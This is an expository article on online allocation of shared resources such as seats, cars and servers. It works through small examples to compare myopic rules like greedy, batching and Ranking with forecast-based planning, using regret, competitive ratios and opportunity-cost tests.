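# Deciding on arrival or planning ahead: myopic and non-myopic allocation of shared resources

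## The two kinds of operator, and one small case worked out

Online resource allocation is the problem of dividing a limited stock among requests that arrive one after another, when each must be answered before the next arrives. Airlines face it with seats, car-sharing companies with cars, cloud providers with servers, and charging networks with charging points. Operations researchers, who also call it revenue management or online selection, have worked on it since the early 1970s, when some airlines began to mix discount and full-fare passengers in the same cabin.

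The operator is the party that holds the stock. An agent is a person or program that arrives and asks for some of it, and the agent's request consists of what it asks for and what that is worth to it. Operators in this literature usually aim to maximize welfare, the sum of the values of the requests they serve. *Dynamic traffic resources allocation under elastic demand of users* (Hayakawa and Hato, 2018) defines welfare this way for a transport service, as the sum of all travellers' rewards over the whole period. Airline papers add up fares instead of values, so their total is revenue.

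A myopic operator answers each request using only the requests it has already seen. A non-myopic operator also considers the requests it expects, and may turn an agent away today to save the resource for a better request tomorrow. Planning ahead requires a forecast and some computing, which both take money and time. The welfare gap is the welfare of the non-myopic policy minus that of the myopic one. In practice, an operator needs to know how large this gap is and when it justifies planning ahead.

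The problem would be much easier if the operator could reverse its decisions. *Resource-Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent for Online Linear Programming without Re-solving* (Lyu, 2026) sets out the standard model, in which the operator sees a request's value and the resources it would use, then irrevocably accepts or rejects it. Some real systems are less strict. Hayakawa and Hato propose a "floating" booking system, in which the operator may move earlier travellers to other trips when a high-value request comes in late, as long as everyone it has accepted still gets a guaranteed minimum of service. This freedom lets the operator correct some early mistakes, so it has less need to foresee them.

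Whether a unit can be reused also matters. A seat on a flight is a single-use resource because the operator can grant it only once. A shared car or a server is reusable because it becomes available again after each use, though the car may be in a different place. The small case below uses single-use units because the calculations are shorter.

### From first-come-first-served to planning ahead

The simplest operator is first-come-first-served. It grants each request that fits on arrival, and never revises the grant. Suppose it has one free car, and two requests arrive a minute apart, the first worth 4 and the second worth 10. The car goes to the first request.

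Batching means collecting requests for a short time and deciding them together. With a two-minute window, the operator sees both requests and gives the car to the one worth 10, but every agent now has to wait for an answer. Another reason to batch, unrelated to comparing values, is that some servers need the same time for a batch whether it holds one job or many, as a graphics processor roughly does when it runs a neural network. *Online Batching with Lookahead* (Christou, Akella and colleagues, 2026) studies such a server. Starting at once reduces the delay for jobs already waiting, while holding off lets the server fill its batch. The paper measures total time in the system, so lower is better.

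An operator can go further and optimise over all the requests it knows about, recalculating whenever something changes. For example, a taxi company might assign its whole fleet across all its open requests to earn the most right now. Its optimisation software may be sophisticated, but the calculation still ignores requests that have not arrived.

Before committing a unit, a non-myopic operator also estimates the welfare that the unit would bring in later and compares it with the value of the current request.

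Authors use "myopic" for different operators on this list, so readers comparing papers need to check which one is meant. Hayakawa and Hato describe first-come-first-served as the trivial baseline among myopic algorithms, while their own myopic algorithm optimises over the requests known so far. In *Sequential Decision-making for Ride-hailing Fleet Control* (2025), a myopic policy picks the best set of decisions for all vehicles at the current moment and ignores the state they lead to. In *On-Trip Matching and Pricing for Shared Rides* (2026), "myopic batching" means the most valuable matching of the riders in the current batch, and the alternative also matches against randomly drawn sequences of future riders. *On Policies for Single-leg Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information* (2018) contrasts "myopic" controls, which maximise revenue at the present instant, with "conservative"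 ones that preserve seats. Other authors call accepting everything that fits "greedy", and *The Dynamic Team Orienteering Problem in Spatial Crowdsourcing* (2026) calls schedules "short-sighted" when a dispatcher re-optimises them on current information alone.

It is convenient to use "myopic" in the broad sense, for any rule that does the best it can with the requests seen so far and ignores future ones. But the size of a reported gain depends on which myopic policy is the baseline. In the example with one car, an operator who foresaw the second request would beat first-come-first-served by 6 but would do no better than two-minute batching. When a paper reports a large gain over first-come-first-served, a short wait without any forecast might have achieved most of it.

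### Two units and two waves of requests

An operator holds two single-use units, and each request is for one unit. At least two requests worth 4 each arrive first, followed by D requests worth 10 each, where D is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The operator knows these probabilities, must answer every request on arrival, and cannot take back a grant.

The operator should always grant a request worth 10, because no later request is worth more. The only decision is therefore how many units to hold back while the requests worth 4 are arriving. A myopic operator holds back none, so it grants both units immediately and collects 8, whatever D turns out to be. Batching does not help unless the batch extends into the second wave. Optimising over known requests does not help either, because they are all worth 4.

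| D | Probability | Keep none | Keep one | Keep both | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected | | 8 | 11 | 10 | 14 |

Keeping one unit earns 4 for certain plus 10 whenever D is at least 1, so the expected welfare is 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 11. Keeping both earns nothing now and 10 for each later request, and since D averages 1, the expected welfare is 10. The last column is the hindsight optimum, the welfare of an operator who knew every request in advance. That operator would keep exactly D units, for an expected welfare of 0.3 × 8 + 0.4 × 14 + 0.3 × 20 = 14.

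The online optimum here is 11. This is the best expected welfare an operator can achieve without knowing the future, given the true probabilities and unlimited computing. The welfare gap is 11 − 8 = 3.

*Dynamic Resource Allocation* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2022) defines an online policy as one whose answer to a request depends only on that request, earlier requests and earlier actions. A policy's regret is the expected welfare of the hindsight optimum minus the policy's own expected welfare. In the small case, the myopic policy has a regret of 6 and the best plan has a regret of 3. The benchmark for regret always needs to be stated, because not everyone uses hindsight. *Online Selection with Disappearing Types* (Arlotto, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate term, the optimality gap, for how far a policy falls short of the online optimum. The best plan, which keeps one unit, has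 an optimality gap of zero.

The competitive ratio measures a policy without using probabilities. It is the smallest share of the hindsight optimum that the policy secures on any sequence of requests. Across the three outcomes in the table, the smallest share is 8 out of 20, or 0.4, for keeping none, 4 out of 8, or 0.5, for keeping one, and zero for keeping both. A full competitive ratio would also cover sequences that the forecast rules out. Ranking policies by their worst case can give a different order from ranking them by their average. Keeping both units beats the myopic policy on average, 10 against 8, but its worst-case share is zero against 0.4.

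### The reservation rule

The three totals 8, 11 and 10 follow from a rule that works for any numbers. Suppose the operator already keeps j − 1 units and considers keeping one more, the j-th. Doing so gives up a sure 4. It brings in 10 only if at least j high-value requests turn up, because otherwise the extra unit stays idle. The change in expected welfare is therefore

10 × P(D ≥ j) − 4.

For j = 1 the change is 10 × 0.7 − 4 = 3, which raises the total from 8 to 11. For j = 2 it is 10 × 0.3 − 4 = −1, which lowers the total to 10. So the operator should keep the j-th unit if 10 × P(D ≥ j) exceeds 4, that is, if the chance of needing it exceeds 4/10. That chance never increases with j, so the operator can check the units in order and stop at the first one that doesn't meet this condition.

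This is Littlewood's rule, which comes from the British airline BOAC. BOAC sold cheaper early-bird fares to passengers who booked at least 21 days ahead. According to McGill and van Ryzin's *Revenue Management* (1999), it then had to decide how many seats to protect for people who book late and pay in full. The airline would turn away full-fare passengers if it protected too few seats and fly with empty seats if it protected too many, and no fixed percentage suited every flight. In *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (1972, reprinted 2005), Littlewood proposed maximising the revenue on a flight instead of the number of passengers, and accepting discount bookings as long as each brings in more than the full-fare revenue it is expected to displace.

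The rule needs the whole distribution of D, not just its average. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (Gudavadze, 2026) gives the example of a flight with 12 unsold premium seats, an average of 4 premium passengers still to come, and enough economy passengers to fill any seat released to them at $200. The rule protects one seat at a premium fare of $220, two at $300, three at $400, five at $600 and six at $1,000. At $1,000 the airline holds back six seats for an expected four passengers, because turning away a premium passenger loses five times as much as flying with an empty seat that an economy passenger would have taken. The demand is invented, so the figures illustrate the rule but are not evidence about real flights.

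Littlewood's rule, like most early work of this type, relies on six simplifying assumptions listed by McGill and van Ryzin: fare classes book one after another, cheaper classes book first, demands for the classes are independent, there are no cancellations or no-shows, there is only one flight, and each booking is for one seat. Fixed booking limits remain optimal if cheap and expensive requests arrive in mixed order, or if the demands depend on each other in certain ways. If any of the other assumptions fails, no fixed set of limits is optimal, and the operator has to recompute its limits as the situation changes.

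### The general rule: value against opportunity cost

The general method is dynamic programming, which solves the problem backwards from the end. Its central object is the value function, a table or formula that gives the expected future welfare from each state of the system. For a single resource the state is the number of units left, x, together with the time, t. If the request that arrives at time t is worth v and asks for a units, then

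V(x, t) = E[ max{ v + V(x − a, t + 1), V(x, t + 1) } ].

The first term in the braces is what the operator gets by accepting, which is the value now plus the future value of the remaining x − a units. The second is what it gets by refusing. The E averages over the requests that might arrive at t. When a is larger than x, the operator must refuse. This is the Bellman equation. *Bellman Error Minimization Via Linear Programming Normalization* (2026) gives it in the form that airlines use for networks of flights, where x is a list of the seats left on every flight.

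A rearrangement turns the equation into an instruction. Accept the request if

v ≥ V(x, t + 1) − V(x − a, t + 1).

The right-hand side is the opportunity cost, the expected future welfare lost by using the units now. McGill and van Ryzin call it the expected displacement cost. *Dynamic Demand Management for Parcel Lockers* (2024) arrives at the same test for a company deciding which parcels to accept into a locker with few free compartments, where the opportunity cost comes from the later customers an accepted parcel displaces.

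In the small case, the three table entries that matter give the future value once the requests worth 4 have stopped, which is 0 with no units left, 7 with one and 10 with two. Giving away one of two units reduces the future value by 10 − 7 = 3, so the operator accepts a request worth 4. Giving away the last unit reduces it by 7 − 0 = 7, so the operator refuses the next request, even though it is identical to the one just accepted. Each unit is worth more when fewer remain, and when requests come in two waves, this leads to the reservation rule.

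The same test covers reusable resources, where a grant changes where and when the unit is next free. Mo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example with one car in *Learned spatial opportunity cost admission for ride-hailing with calibrated thresholds*. The car is idle downtown when a passenger offers $19 for a ride to the airport. If it goes, it has a 0.8 probability of picking up a $20 ride back, worth $16 on average. If it stays, it can serve one later airport ride at $100, if anyone requests one. The number of such requests follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for independent random arrivals) with mean 0.36, so the chance of at least one is about 0.302 and waiting is worth $30.23 on average. The opportunity cost of going is $30.23 − $16 = $14.23, which is less than the $19 fare, so the car should go.

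For much larger problems, the table of values becomes too big to compute, because a fleet has vastly more states than a single car. Operators then use approximations, and a common one replaces random demand with its average. In the airport example, this treats 0.36 expected requests as 0.36 of a certain ride and so values waiting at $36. The estimated opportunity cost is then $36 − $16 = $20, and the plan rejects the $19 passenger. The $36 is too high because it counts the second and third requests of a busy evening as if one car could serve them too.

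### When planning gains nothing

The gap of 3 in the small case depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose the operator has more units and exactly two requests worth 4 arrive in the first wave.

| Units | Myopic | Online optimum | Hindsight | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 8.2 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 16.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

Four units are enough for everyone in every outcome, so any policy that grants what it can does as well as hindsight. Three units are sometimes too few, but the myopic operator still does as well as the reservation rule. It grants two units to the first wave and has one left, the same number the rule would have kept.

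The gap also closes when the requests are closer in value. Suppose there are again two units, but the early requests are worth v instead of 4. Keeping none earns 2v, keeping one earns 7 + v, keeping both earns 10, and hindsight earns 10 + v. For v between 3 and 7, the best plan keeps one unit and beats the myopic policy by 7 − v. From v = 7 upwards the gap is zero, because a sure v is then worth at least as much as a 0.7 chance of 10. When v reaches 10, all requests are worth the same and the myopic policy earns 20, which equals the hindsight optimum.

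When v = 7, the myopic policy earns 14 and the hindsight optimum earns 17, a regret of 3, yet no plan can improve on the myopic policy. A large regret is therefore not in itself a reason to start planning. Studies often report only the regret, because the hindsight optimum is usually far easier to compute than the online optimum, but regret alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall a forecast would recover.

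### Where the missing welfare goes

The distance from the myopic policy to hindsight can be cut into pieces that have different remedies. Let M be the welfare of the myopic policy, P that of the non-myopic policy the operator can actually run, O the online optimum and H the hindsight optimum. Then

H − M = (P − M) + (O − P) + (H − O).

P − M is the gain from planning. O − P is the loss from using an approximation when the full dynamic programme takes too much computing to solve. H − O is the loss from not knowing the future, which no amount of computing can recover. In the small case, the operator can find the best plan by hand, so P equals O and the split is 6 = 3 + 0 + 3.

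Suppose instead that each early request is worth 2 and the operator plans with average demand. The average of D is 1, so the operator plans for exactly one request worth 10, keeps one unit and earns 7 + 2 = 9 on average. The reservation rule would have kept both units, since 10 × 0.3 is more than 2, and would have earned 10. The myopic policy earns 4 and hindsight earns 12. Of the difference of 8, planning with average demand gains 5, using the average instead of the full distribution of D loses 1, and not knowing D in advance loses 2.

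Planning ahead can also earn less than not planning. In the airport example, a greedy operator accepts the passenger and earns $19 + $16 = $35 on average. The plan built on average demand refuses the passenger and earns $30.23, which is $4.77 less, despite using a forecast. Mo and colleagues keep this easily computed plan but adjust its cutoff to whatever earns the most on days set aside for testing. In the example, lowering the cutoff from $20 to $19 is enough.

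Besbes and colleagues avoid solving the dynamic programme in another way. Whenever a request arrives, their policy, Repeatedly Act using Multiple Simulations, simulates many possible futures. For each one, it calculates the best total achievable with hindsight after accepting the request and after refusing it, then chooses the option with the higher average. In the small case with exactly two requests worth 4, accepting the earlier one gives an average total of 12.2 and refusing it gives 12.8, so the policy refuses. When the later one arrives, accepting gives 11 and refusing gives 10, so the policy accepts. The dynamic programme makes these two decisions in the opposite order, but the policy still ends with one unit kept and an expected welfare of 11. It refuses the earlier request because its estimates are slightly optimistic. Each simulated future assumes that the operator will know, when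 the later request worth 4 arrives, whether the unit has a better use.

Besbes and colleagues define the loss from ignorance, which no policy can avoid, as the smallest regret that any online policy can achieve. Arlotto and colleagues use a larger version of the small case to prove that this loss can grow without limit as the problem gets longer. Over T periods, requests worth 1/2 arrive in the first half and requests worth 1 in the second, each period bringing a request with probability 1/2, and the operator has 3T/8 units. Even the best online policy falls short of hindsight by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the square root of T, because the operator must decide how many units to save for the second half before seeing any of its demand. Each saved unit that goes unused could have served a request worth 1/2, and each unit it fails to save serves a request worth 1/2 instead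 of one worth 1, so the operator loses 1/2 per unit either way.

With T = 800, the operator has 300 units and expects 200 high-value requests, with a standard deviation of 10. Its best plan is to reserve 200 units for them. The actual number typically differs from 200 by about 8, and not knowing it in advance loses about 4 in value. The best plan therefore earns about 246, compared with about 250 with hindsight. The myopic policy earns about 200, because it fills about 200 units with requests worth 1/2 and has only 100 left for high-value ones. Planning closes about 92% of the gap between the myopic policy and hindsight, compared with half in the two-unit case. Random variation is smaller relative to the total when there are many requests, so a large operator with a sound forecast can earn nearly as much as it would with hindsight.

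Some businesses can reduce the loss from ignorance by making agents ask earlier. A lookahead window is how far into the future the operator can see actual requests, as a hotel does with advance bookings. Bray (2026), in *An Ω(log(N)/N) Lookahead is Sufficient to Bound Costs*, uses such a window to further split the loss from ignorance into uncertainty that clears up inside the window and uncertainty that lies beyond it. His model has N servers and two classes of customer. His benchmark is an imaginary system in which customers arrive and leave at a perfectly steady rate, and it performs better than even an operator with hindsight. The gap between the two is the loss from volatility, which remains even for an operator who foresees everything. In the two-wave case, a window raises welfare from 11 to 14 if it reveals D before the operator answers the first wave, and otherwise has no effect.

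### The break-even test

Planning ahead is worthwhile when P − M is larger than the cost of forecasting and computing over the same period. In the small case, where one round is one run through both waves, that cost must be less than 3 per round. The test does not use H or O. An operator who set the planning budget by the gap to hindsight would be willing to spend up to 6 per round here, and could lose up to 3 of it.

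Forecasting often has a one-time cost, while the gain recurs each round. Suppose collecting the data and estimating the probabilities of D costs 600. If computing is free, the forecast breaks even after 200 rounds, and if computing costs 1 per round, after 300. An operator who faces this choice once a year should skip the forecast and grant both units. The gain of 3 also depends on the probabilities being right, because keeping a unit is better than granting both only if the chance of at least one request worth 10 is above 0.4.

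The hindsight optimum gives an upper bound on the value of further information. An operator who already plans well earns 11, so even a perfect forecast of D would add at most 3 per round.

The computing burden depends on when the work is done. McGill and van Ryzin cite a 1995 report that a large reservations system had to handle five thousand transactions per second at peak times, which left milliseconds for each answer. Airlines computed their booking limits beforehand, and the reservations system only checked whether a fare class was open. No airline evaluated each request in full at that speed. In the small case, the advance work gives one number, the one unit to keep, and the operator then answers a request worth 4 by checking whether more than one unit is left.

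When the limits have to follow events more closely, each request again needs more computation, and how much depends on the method. One method solves a linear programme (an optimisation over all resources at once) at every arrival. Lyu's method instead keeps a price for each resource and adjusts it after every request. This takes a number of steps proportional to the number of resources, and in his experiments it ran orders of magnitude faster than re-solving while losing little welfare.

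The same test therefore applies at every step up in sophistication, with the simpler plan replacing the myopic policy as the baseline. Mo and colleagues replayed ten working days of New York taxi requests with three fleet sizes. Their policy earned between 6.53% and 20.56% more than accepting every feasible ride. It earned 1.24% to 2.54% less than the best rival method, but took only about one-eleventh of that method's average time per decision. A company that already runs the faster plan would therefore gain only a percent or two by switching, and would need about eleven times the computing for each waiting passenger.

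## Proofs for the worst case: deciding on arrival with no forecast

In the small case the operator knew the probabilities of later demand. An airline opening a new route has no past demand from which to estimate them, and a company whose competitors can change their prices overnight may not trust the records it has. Without probabilities the operator cannot maximise expected welfare, but it can still consider how badly a rule might do, which the competitive ratio measures. Proofs about this ratio usually involve an adversary who knows the rule and picks the sequence of arrivals on which it does worst.

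### Greedy serves at least half

When every request is worth the same and the units are identical, greedy does as well as the best allocation in hindsight, because it makes no difference who gets the units. Greedy can lose welfare when the units differ and some agents can use only some of them.

An operator has a van and a sedan. A solo traveller arrives who could ride in either, and a minute later a family arrives who needs the van. If a greedy rule has already assigned the van to the traveller, it serves one request when both could have been served. Giving out the sedan first does not improve the worst case, because the second request could instead be one that only the sedan can serve. Refusing the traveller is worse, because if no one else arrives, the rule serves no requests when it could have served one. So no rule that decides on arrival without randomising can guarantee serving more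 than half as many requests as would be possible with hindsight.

Greedy always serves at least half as many requests as the hindsight optimum. We can prove this by pairing each request the optimum serves with the unit it receives there. If greedy turned one of these requests away, it must already have granted the paired unit to another request, since greedy rejects a request only when no suitable unit is free. So in every pair, greedy served the request, used the unit, or both. If greedy makes G grants, it serves G requests and uses G units. Each of these 2G requests and units belongs to at most one pair, so the optimum serves at most 2G requests.

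### Ranking: shuffle once, then be greedy

The operator can do better against the adversary by tossing a fair coin to choose between the van and the sedan. It can then still serve the family half the time, and it serves 1.5 of the 2 requests on average. This assumes the adversary fixes the sequence before the toss.

Making a new random choice for each request does not raise the guarantee, however. Suppose there are 100 vans and 100 sedans. First, 100 solo travellers arrive, and each can use any van or one particular sedan, a different sedan for each traveller. Then 100 families arrive, and each can use only one particular van, a different van for each family. With hindsight, an operator could serve all 200 requests. An operator who picks at random among the free cars serves only about 103, because each traveller has up to 100 vans to choose from and a single sedan, and so almost always gets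 a van.

*An Optimal Algorithm for On-line Bipartite Matching* (Karp, Vazirani and Vazirani, 1990) gives a remedy, a rule called Ranking. It shuffles the units into a random order once, before the first request, and then gives each request the highest-placed free unit it can use. With the same cars, Ranking serves about 137 requests. If a van is still free after dozens of travellers could have taken it, it is probably low in the order, so the next traveller's own sedan is often above it. Ranking therefore tends to save the units that many agents can use, even though the operator knows nothing about the families to come.

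On any sequence, Ranking serves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, of the hindsight number. The survey *Online Matching* (Huang, Tang and Wajc, 2024) makes the proof manageable by treating the rule as a market. Each unit gets a random number w between 0 and 1 and a price of e^(w−1), which lies between 1/e and 1. A granted request is worth 1 to its agent, and each agent takes the cheapest available unit it can use. Ordering units by price is the same as shuffling them, so this is Ranking, and the prices are only for bookkeeping. For each grant, the proof credits the price to the unit and 1 minus the price to the agent.

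Now take an agent and the unit u that the hindsight optimum gives it. Run the market without u, and let p be the price the agent pays there, or 1 if it gets nothing. Then put u back. Two things follow:

- The agent still pays at most p. An extra unit never narrows anyone's choice, because whoever takes it leaves free the unit they would have taken instead.
- If u's price is below p, someone takes u. Should it still be free when the agent arrives, it is the cheapest unit on offer, and the agent takes it.

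The agent's credit is therefore at least 1 − p. The unit's expected credit is at least the integral of e^(w−1) over the draws w that put its price below p, which is p − 1/e. These bounds add up to 1 − 1/e for every p. Summing over all the pairs in the hindsight optimum gives the guarantee.

No online rule can guarantee more, even if it uses randomisation. *Tighter bounds for online bipartite matching* (Feige, 2018) reviews the proofs that, for a certain random family of sequences on which an allocation chosen in hindsight serves n requests, no online rule serves more than (1 − 1/e)n plus a constant. *Online Bipartite Matching and Adwords* (Vazirani, 2022) describes how a generalised version of the problem influenced the search advertising market.

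Ranking is still a myopic policy that grants every request it can. It adds only one shuffle at the start to greedy, which raises the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.632 with almost no extra computation.

### A tiny request followed by a large one

Both guarantees depend on a unit being worth the same to every agent who can use it. Suppose the operator has one car, and a request worth 0.01 arrives before a request worth 100. Greedy grants the car to the first request and earns one ten-thousandth of the hindsight optimum. The adversary can make the first request's value arbitrarily small, so greedy has no worst-case guarantee above zero.

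Randomising helps very little here. Suppose up to k requests arrive, each worth a thousand times the one before. The operator can grant its car only once, so its probabilities of granting the k requests sum to at most 1, and at least one request has a probability of 1/k or less. The adversary ends the sequence right after that request, which then accounts for nearly all of the possible welfare, and the operator achieves an expected welfare of little more than 1/k of that. Since k can be as large as we like, no rule can guarantee a positive fraction of the possible welfare.

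The guarantee of one half holds again if the operator may drop an earlier grant for a better one. Huang and colleagues describe this for display advertising, where an advertiser pays only for the most valuable of the ad slots it receives. The greedy rule, which places each slot where it adds the most value, achieves at least half of the hindsight optimum. The best rule in their survey guarantees 0.536 of that optimum.

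### A cap that needs only the two values

Operators who cannot take back a grant need another remedy. *Toward Robust Revenue Management* (Ball and Queyranne, 2009) presents one for airline bookings that needs only the list of possible fares and no demand forecast.

Suppose each request has one of two values, and let r be the low value divided by the high value. The operator has n units. It grants at most a share x of them to low-value requests, and it grants every high-value request as long as a unit is free. The adversary first sends n low-value requests. If it stops there, the operator has filled a share x of its units when it could have filled them all, so it earns a fraction x of the hindsight optimum. If the adversary then sends n high-value requests, the operator earns a fraction xr + (1 − x) = 1 − x(1 − r) of the hindsight optimum.

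A larger x helps when the adversary stops and hurts when it goes on. The worse of the two shares is largest when they are equal:

x = 1 − x(1 − r), so x = 1/(2 − r).

The cap on the share of capacity given to lower-value requests and the competitive ratio are both 1/(2 − r), where r is the lower value divided by the higher. For the values 4 and 10, r is 0.4, so both equal 1/1.6, or 62.5%. An operator with 80 units grants at most 50 of them to requests worth 4.

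| Sequence | Greedy | Cap of 50 | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 requests worth 4, then nothing | 320 | 200 | 320 |
| 80 requests worth 4, then 80 worth 10 | 320 | 500 | 800 |
| Smaller share of hindsight | 0.4 | 0.625 | |

No other sequence gives the cap a lower ratio. If the units run out, at most a share x of them went to low-value requests, so the operator has earned at least as much as in the second row. If they do not run out, the operator has served every high-value request and lost only the low-value ones above the cap, which is at worst the situation in the first row. No other rule can do better, because every rule must accept some average share x of the opening low-value requests before the operator knows whether high-value ones will follow. Hwang, Jaillet and Manshadi (2018), in *Online Resource Allocation under Partially Predictable Demand*, quote the same formula as the optimum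 for two fares. The ratio never falls below one half, however small r is.

The cap refuses requests that could be served, so it is not quite myopic, but unlike Littlewood's rule, it uses no forecast.

In the small case with two units, the 62.5% cap is 1.25 units, which the operator can achieve on average by keeping one unit back three times out of four and none otherwise. The cap's expected welfare is 0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 8 = 10.25, compared with 8 for the myopic policy and 11 for the best plan. An operator who knows only that requests may be worth 4 or 10 can therefore get most of the gain from planning. A forecast that costs 600 would need 800 rounds to recover its cost against the cap, instead of 200 against the myopic policy. The cap does this well partly by luck, because the best plan for these probabilities also keeps one unit back.

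With more than two values the guarantee weakens. *Single-Leg Revenue Management with Advice* (Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar, 2022) gives the general formula. The lowest fare contributes 1, each higher fare contributes 1 minus the fraction (next lower fare ÷ that fare), and the ratio is 1 divided by the sum of these terms. For fares of $100, $200, $400 and $800, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5, and the ratio is 0.4. On a plane with 100 seats, the airline sells at most 40 seats at $100, at most 60 at $200 or less, and at most 80 at $400 or less. If fares could take any value from $100 to $800, the sum would grow to 1 + ln 8 and the ratio would drop to about 0.325.

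They also prove that any rule with fixed limits of this type earns the least from a given set of customers when the lowest-paying ones arrive first. Airlines tend to sell their discount seats early, so the adversary's order is realistic even if the numbers it chooses are not.

The cap requires the operator to know what each request is worth. A shop that posts one price doesn't know this, so it may sell a unit for 1 to a customer willing to pay 4. *On Policies for Single-leg Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information* achieves the same ratio by drawing the price at random. With possible prices of 1, 2 and 4, the shop starts at 1 with probability one half and at 2 or 4 with probability one quarter each. A lone customer willing to pay 4 then brings in 2 on average, which is half of the most the shop could have earned and matches the guarantee. As the stock runs down, higher prices become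 more likely.

### Where myopic rules keep half after all

Greedy lost its guarantee because one small request could use up a unit worth far more to someone else. For some reusable resources this cannot happen, and the guarantee of one half holds again.

Gong and colleagues proved in *Online Assortment Optimization with Reusable Resources* (2021) that a myopic seller of rentals earns at least half as much as a seller who knows the preferences of every future user and the probabilities of every rental time. The seller has several products with a fixed number of units of each. When a user arrives, the seller chooses which available products to show. The user picks one with some probability or leaves, and a rented unit comes back after a random time. The myopic seller shows the set with the highest expected revenue from the current user alone.

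The result requires that the rental time not depend on the user, though it may depend on the product. If a car always stays out for d days, then whenever a seller with hindsight rents out a car that the myopic seller cannot, the myopic seller's own rental of that car is still running. The seller with hindsight can start only one rental of the car during those d days, so each myopic rental blocks at most one of the other seller's rentals, and the counting proof for greedy still works. If the time depends on the user, one myopic rental can block many. For example, suppose every rental earns the same fee. One renter takes the only car for thirty days, and thirty others then ask for it, one a day, for a day each. The myopic seller collects one fee, while the seller with hindsight collects thirty. Gong and colleagues proved that no online rule has a useful guarantee in this more general setting.

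A seller with many units of each product can achieve a competitive ratio above one half without a forecast of its users. *Asymptotically Optimal Competitive Ratio for Online Allocation of Reusable Resources* (2020) gives a rule that reaches 1 − 1/e, the best possible ratio, for any distribution of rental times when capacities are large. The rule has to balance being greedy against conserving units, which is harder than with single-use stock because a rented unit may return soon.

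Chan and Farias (2008), in *Stochastic Depletion Problems*, found a similar guarantee for a wide class of problems in which the operator works through a stock of items, such as calls waiting in a call centre. At each step it chooses an activity, for example which server takes which call. Some calls finish, at random, and each one earns a reward that may shrink with the caller's wait but never grows. The myopic operator picks the activity with the highest expected reward in the current step. It earns at least half as much as the best plan if two conditions hold:

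- Having more calls waiting never lowers the welfare that the best plan can still earn.
- An extra waiting call never adds more to that welfare than the reward for finishing it now.

The proof works backwards from the last step, where the myopic choice is also the best choice. At an earlier step, let M be the myopic operator's expected reward from that step alone and B the best plan's. B is at most M because the myopic choice maximizes immediate reward. By the first condition, the best plan can earn no more afterwards than it could if it had finished nothing in this step. By the second condition, that amount is at most M plus the best future reward available from the myopic operator's position, because the two positions differ only by the calls that the myopic operator finished. The best plan's total is therefore at most B + M plus this future reward. We already know from the later steps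 that the myopic operator earns at least half of this future reward, so its total is at least half of the best plan's.

Chan and Farias verify the conditions for two families of problems, both with items that finish independently of one another. In one, the rewards have diminishing returns, and in the other, each item has its own reward, which falls over time. The call centre belongs to the second family if a server can interrupt a call and return to it later. Their proof that half is the limit uses an example like that of the van and the sedan. One job pays 1 and can wait, while another pays slightly less than 1 and must be done now. The myopic operator does the better-paid job and loses the other, while the best plan does both.

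A seat on a flight breaks the second condition, because selling it now for 4 could rule out selling it later for 10. A server that spends a minute on a minor call loses only that minute. If the best choice within each step is too hard to compute exactly, a weaker guarantee still holds. An operator who always gets at least half of the best immediate reward earns at least a third of the best plan's total.

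### Batching, and what the delay costs

Batching improves the guarantee, but not if the operator only finds the best assignment for each batch. If the solo traveller is alone in one batch and the family is alone in the next, the best assignment for the first batch may still give the traveller the van.

*Batching and Optimal Multi-stage Bipartite Allocations* (Feng and Niazadeh, 2022) gives the best possible rule when requests arrive in K batches, which guarantees 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K of the hindsight optimum. In early batches the rule spreads requests evenly over the units so that no type runs out. It relaxes this with each batch, and in the last it simply maximises welfare. Suppose there are 100 vans and 100 sedans, and the first of two batches is 100 solo travellers who can use either. The rule puts 50 in vans and 50 in sedans. If the second batch is 100 families who need vans, it can serve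 only 50 of them. It has then served 150 requests out of a possible 200, which matches the 3/4 guarantee for two batches.

The result holds only if there are many units of each type or the operator can split units. Units may differ in value, but each must be worth the same to every agent who can use it, unless the operator can drop earlier grants, as in display advertising.

The guarantee depends on the number of batches in the whole sequence. The table assumes that requests arrive evenly over a 12-hour day and are answered at the end of each batch, with all batches the same length.

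| Batches in the day | Guarantee | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 hours |
| 2 | 0.750 | 3 hours |
| 3 | 0.704 | 2 hours |
| 10 | 0.651 | 36 minutes |
| 720 | 0.632 | 30 seconds |

The guarantee counts only the value of the requests served, not the value agents lose by waiting. If a three-hour wait takes more than about 16% off the value of a ride, two batches a day guarantee less than an immediate answer. With ten batches, the threshold is about 3% for a 36-minute wait. These figures don't account for agents who give up and go elsewhere. The rule suits cases where waiting does little harm, such as Feng and Niazadeh's example of video advertising, where a platform can decide on an advert at any time before the video reaches the break.

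### Ordinary days

One-minute batches add less than a thousandth to the worst-case guarantee, yet Feng and Niazadeh note that Uber, Lyft and DiDi have all reported substantial efficiency improvements from batching. Both can be true because the companies measured results on actual days, while the guarantee covers the worst possible day.

As in the small case, the rule with the better worst case may earn less on the days an operator actually faces. Suppose that 60 requests worth 4 and 20 worth 10 arrive every day for the 80 units. Greedy serves them all and earns 440, the same as hindsight, while the cap turns away ten of the requests worth 4 and earns 400. Greedy's ratio is 0.4 and the cap's is 0.625, so an operator who chose by ratio would use the cap and earn 40 less a day on this route. Hwang and colleagues call policies derived from worst-case analysis too conservative for this reason.

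The ratios are also a poor guide to the welfare gap, because they compare a rule with the best allocation in hindsight on a sequence chosen to hurt that rule. Even the mild assumption that agents arrive in random order raises Ranking's guarantee from 0.632 to 0.696, according to Huang and colleagues.

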